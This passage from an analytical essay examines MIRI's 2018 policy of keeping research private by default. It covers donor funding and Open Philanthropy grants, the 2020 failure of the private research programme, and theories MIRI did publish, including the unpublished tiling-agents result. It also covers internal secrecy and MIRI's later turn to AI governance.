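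A donor could divide the value of a group's public work by its whole budget, counting the private work as worth nothing and treating anything useful in it as a bonus. If half of a group's spending goes on private research, its public research has to be twice as good per dollar to compete with a fully open group. This rule is practical, and Larks came close to it in 2020 when he praised what MIRI had released but objected that the organisation was too large to fund on that basis. But the rule tends to favour groups that keep little private, so groups would still face the financial pressure to disclose that worried Larks.

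### Where the money came from

Donors kept funding MIRI after it announced the policy. It opened its annual fundraiser that same month, and MIRI (2018) reported that 345 donors gave $946,981, an average of about $2,700 each. This passed its first target of $500,000 but fell short of the second, $1.2 million. Nobody knows how much these donors would have given if MIRI had been more open.

Spending doubled over the next two years. Larks reported that MIRI spent $3.75 million in 2018, and his later reviews give these figures, in which reserves include both cash and pledged funding:

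| Year | Spending | Reserves at year's end | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6 million | $9.35 million | 1.4 years |
| 2020 | $7.5 million | $13.4 million | 2.1 years |
| 2021 | about $7.5 million | about $30 million | about 5 years |

Much of the rise in 2021 came from large cryptocurrency gifts. Larks generally thought charities did not need much more than about 18 months of runway, and that larger reserves increased the risk of them "going rogue", because they no longer had to convince donors of their value. At the end of 2021, MIRI had about five years of runway.

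MIRI's largest regular supporter in these years was Open Philanthropy, which advised the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on their giving. Open Philanthropy had struggled to judge MIRI's research even when it was public. It gave only $500,000 in 2016, with strong reservations about the research agenda. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains that the organization changed its mind after a machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of logical induction. It does not name the reviewer, but says the person was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy then awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

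Most of the advice Open Philanthropy received still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but after the review it thought the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. An expert had read the work and vouched for it, much as Larks later proposed, but that work was a published theory.

Open Philanthropy's next grant came in February 2019, three months after MIRI announced the policy. MIRI (2019) first reported it as $2,112,500 over two years, alongside $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy raised its grant to $2,652,500 that November. In April 2020 it awarded a further $7,703,750 over two years, which MIRI (2020) called its largest grant to date. Together with the remainder of the 2019 grant, this would cover roughly 60 per cent of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

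A committee set the size of both grants. It consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*. Members read material the applicants had submitted, met to discuss it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged their votes.

Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) that it saw the "basic pros and cons" of supporting MIRI much as it had before, and it repeated this in 2020. It did not mention the nondisclosure policy either time, or say whether any committee member had read private research. Members may have, since MIRI could have included some in its application. But the reasons Open Philanthropy gave in public came from an assessment it had made before the policy, based largely on a theory that anyone could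 read.

The grants therefore provided only part of Larks's second remedy. Smaller donors could see that well-informed people had voted to support MIRI, but not how much those people knew about the secret work. Larks also criticised Open Philanthropy's practice of deliberately covering only 50 or 60 per cent of a charity's needs, because outside donors then had to do their own research before making up the rest. That research was especially hard in MIRI's case.

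### What an outsider could confirm

During MIRI's fundraiser in late 2025, a donor asked for basic facts about its private projects, and a MIRI employee replied. Without describing any results, an organisation can disclose how many people work on a project, what it costs, when it began, and whether anyone outside has reviewed it. A donor using Kosoy's rule could then work out how much of the budget had paid for the published work, and a donor hoping for Larks's second remedy could learn whether anyone had applied it. Neither could tell from these facts alone that the research was good.

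Outsiders can vouch for unpublished research most easily when its claims can be tested. Suppose a team said it could break a cipher but would not publish its method. An independent expert could give the team encrypted messages and check whether it decrypted them correctly. Anyone vouching for MIRI's private research would instead have had to judge whether an unfinished theory was likely to produce useful results.

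## What came of the private research and of the policy?

The people doing the private research, who were best placed to judge it, reported steady progress for two years, but in December 2020 they concluded that the programme had largely failed.

### From steady progress to failure

In its review of 2018, MIRI said its progress on the new research directions was steady and significant, but "significantly slower than we'd like", partly because of the usual difficulties of writing software. The policy also made progress on MIRI's older programme harder to measure. Earlier in 2018, Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas of agent foundations. The published work fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. MIRI cautioned that this comparison was a poor guide to its overall progress, because more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant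 expected. It then stopped making such predictions because it did not know what it would disclose in 2019.

That December, Soares told MIRI's donors that progress had been "slower than expected" but steady. He based this on feeling less confused each week. For example, he and his colleagues might notice that order theory, the mathematics of how things are ranked, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed at how much time he had spent sorting out his own frameworks, but he expected exciting results "reasonably soon". A year later he had given up on the project as his main work. His sense of growing clarity was a poor guide to whether the project would succeed, and donors had almost no other evidence about it.

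MIRI had hoped to raise $1 million in its 2019 fundraiser. The *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) gives the total as $601,120, compared with about $950,000 a year earlier. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* mentions that some donors lacked the data to compare MIRI with other charities, but also that changes in US tax law had affected giving.

MIRI announced the change of course in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Soares wrote there that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the centre of their work. They thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. Soares did not know whether the problem was how they had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff tried to rescue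 the project, others moved on to new experiments, and some left. Larks reported a year later that most of the engineers had left.

MIRI disclosed almost nothing about the failed work. Soares restated the project's general aim, but he described no design the team had tried, no partial result and no obstacle. Negative results help other researchers avoid repeating failed approaches. MIRI had some reason to withhold the details, because if the theory could still be made to work, it might also still be dangerous. But without them, nobody outside MIRI could help Soares work out why the project had failed.

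The way the research ended counts in MIRI's favour. Larks had worried about talented teams spending years on pointless work in isolation, but MIRI gave up its largest programme after about four years and said so publicly. It also held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans to show donors first. During the pandemic, many of its researchers had lived and worked together in rural areas, and they found that this helped them test ideas and change direction faster. MIRI called the move away from the 2017 directions the biggest of these changes. Its internal criticism therefore worked in the end, though outside critics might have found the problem sooner.

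### What MIRI published in the meantime

MIRI also kept most of its other research private by default in 2020. The theory it did publish came from these other programmes, so it reveals little about the withheld project. Three pieces stand out:

- Cartesian frames, by Garrabrant, are a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. A frame is like a table in which each row is something the agent might do, each column is a way the environment might be, and each cell gives the resulting world. The same world can be divided into many such tables, so what counts as "the agent" depends on the division.
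- Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. An ordinary Bayesian needs a probability for everything. An infra-Bayesian can learn that every second symbol in a sequence is 0, leave the others open, and choose the plan that does best in the worst case.
- Finite factored sets, which Garrabrant published in 2021, are a way to work out which of two variables comes first. If someone tosses two coins, the result of the first toss depends on one coin and the total number of heads depends on both. The first result counts as earlier because everything that determines it also helps to determine the total.

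In late 2021 MIRI also released long discussions in which Yudkowsky explained his views, including a debate with Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Around the same time, Soares announced a bounty for the Visible Thoughts Project, which sought records of text-based role-playing games that included the game master's thoughts, to use as training data for language models. This deep learning project had to be public because MIRI was asking strangers to write the records.

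### The missing tiling agents paper

In 2018 Soares said he had solved the original tiling agents problem and would publish the solution, so that result should have reached the public under any reading of the policy.

The problem arises for an agent that acts only when it can prove an action is safe. Before building a successor that follows the same rule, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. Because the successor reasons the same way, the agent would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable in general, and Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents a consistent system of this kind from doing that. The agent could still approve a successor with weaker powers of proof, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last.

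In its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI told donors that its other recent results in agent foundations were "relatively small" compared with two papers, Soares's and one that came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*. MIRI still called Soares's paper "forthcoming" in its review of 2018, and the paper is not in the publication list on MIRI's website. LessWrong's index of posts on tiling agents lists nothing by Soares after January 2015.

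Demski, who left MIRI in 2024, has continued to work on tiling. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the obstacle from Löb's theorem in its summary of earlier work and mentions no solution by Soares there. The paper studies agents that weigh expected outcomes instead of proving that actions are safe. Its first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan in advance, in a world where only behaviour affects the outcome. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because a plan that produces the same behaviour without any modification is just as good. Demski and his co-authors found this unsatisfying, since an agent that settles everything at the start has no later self that it needs to trust.

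MIRI seems never to have published Soares's solution. Demski (2024) wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that there were many unpublished results and ideas about tiling, and that he knew of nobody else from the earlier efforts who was still working on it. He had also lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, so the solution would probably be less useful to him now than in 2018. Soares had not described the solution as dangerous. It apparently stayed private because writing papers had become a low priority, which suggests that a nondisclosure default can also keep harmless results from other researchers.

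### Secrecy among colleagues

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor describes secret projects from 2015 to 2017 that colleagues could not ask about. She left before MIRI announced the policy, so she saw how it began but not how it worked afterwards. Soares replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting her memories but had misunderstood him in places. His main example was an idea for using AI to design nanotechnology, which he said he had held less confidently than she implied. He did not address what she had written about secrecy.

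*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes a later project under Soares. According to Kwa, Soares would not tell the team about most of his detailed models because they were too close to capabilities insights. Kwa thought the team had needed someone with more research experience, and he wished it had been given concrete problems to solve. When he asked Soares for advice about some directions he had been exploring for months, he learned that Soares had never been very excited about them. One team member later said the project should have become less private as it went on, since by then the team had ideas of its own that needed feedback.

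This fits badly with one of the main reasons Soares gave for the policy in 2018, that researchers would be able to share ideas inside MIRI first and worry about their dangers later. Kwa's team worked with MIRI's most senior researcher and still could not hear most of what he thought. There are good security reasons to tell secrets only to people who need them, and a temporary team of newcomers is an obvious group to exclude. But free discussion then mainly benefits a small inner group, and the newcomers have to do research without the ideas that are supposed to guide it.

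### Did the policy hide MIRI's pessimism?

Some people have complained that secrecy also kept donors from learning how pessimistic MIRI's leaders were. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that donors could reasonably be angry if Yudkowsky had known for years that he had no workable plan for alignment and had not said so. The commenter did not accuse MIRI of breaking a promise, because MIRI had been open about withholding information. Another replied that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have one.

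MIRI was public about its general pessimism. By December 2020, it was describing its research leaders as "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals. It added that they had lost hope in their own approach without coming to think better of anyone else's, and that they were still looking for a plan that might work.

The complaint is stronger for the years before that, when donors heard a hopeful account of the private work. Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody behind the new directions expected the research to die out soon, and that some hoped it would lead to ways to attack every basic alignment problem. He still expected good results at the end of 2019. He may well have believed this, but donors could not check whether the research justified his optimism, or tell when it no longer did.

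### The turn to policy

Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the alignment field was "very unlikely" to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI therefore turned to policy and public communication, reversing its 2018 position of leaving outreach to others. A reader of the update welcomed the change but wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could adapt to such different work.

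MIRI's publication list has 14 entries for 2015, 12 for 2016, 7 for 2017 and 2 for 2018, so the decline began before the policy. It has 3 for 2019, 3 for 2020 and 2021 together, and none for 2022 or 2023. The list leaves out most blog posts, where much of MIRI's public theory appeared, so it understates how much MIRI published. The seven papers from 2024 and 2025 are all about governance. One sets out an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and others deal with how countries could verify such an agreement or halt dangerous AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares also published a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025.

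It is unclear whether the 2018 rule is still in force. MIRI does not seem to have repealed it, but its governance researchers evidently publish routinely, since a proposed treaty has no effect unless governments read it. When a donor asked about withheld projects during *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), the employee who replied described closed research as a stance MIRI had adopted years earlier and did not say it had ended. The employee thought people now made too much of it. MIRI's reluctance to publish full lists of its projects and spending came mainly from wanting to try unusual things without having to justify each one. The rule may still cover any technical alignment research MIRI does, but there is little public sign of such research.

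Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky seems to have published a view on whether the policy was right. Soares at least kept to its main idea, since he withheld his models from Kwa's team and in 2023 still expected that interpretability research would have to be kept private if it succeeded.

### The feared effect on capabilities

Publishing MIRI's work from 2017 to 2020 probably would not have sped up AI by much. Since 2018, AI has advanced mainly because companies trained ever larger neural networks with gradient descent, the method MIRI had hoped to replace. Soares had conceded in advance that his worry would matter less if deep learning was already close to AGI. MIRI also could not get its alternative to gradient descent to work, so it is hard to see how it would have given anyone else much of an advantage. For the same reasons, publishing might not have done much for alignment either.

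This is still a guess, because outsiders have not seen the research. A failed project can produce useful ideas, and Soares evidently still believed that some of his were close to capabilities insights when he supervised Kwa's team. As a rough comparison, three theories that MIRI did publish (Cartesian frames, infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets) do not seem to have changed how companies train language models. But MIRI was more likely to release work that it considered safe, so its public theories would probably look harmless even if some of its private ones were not.
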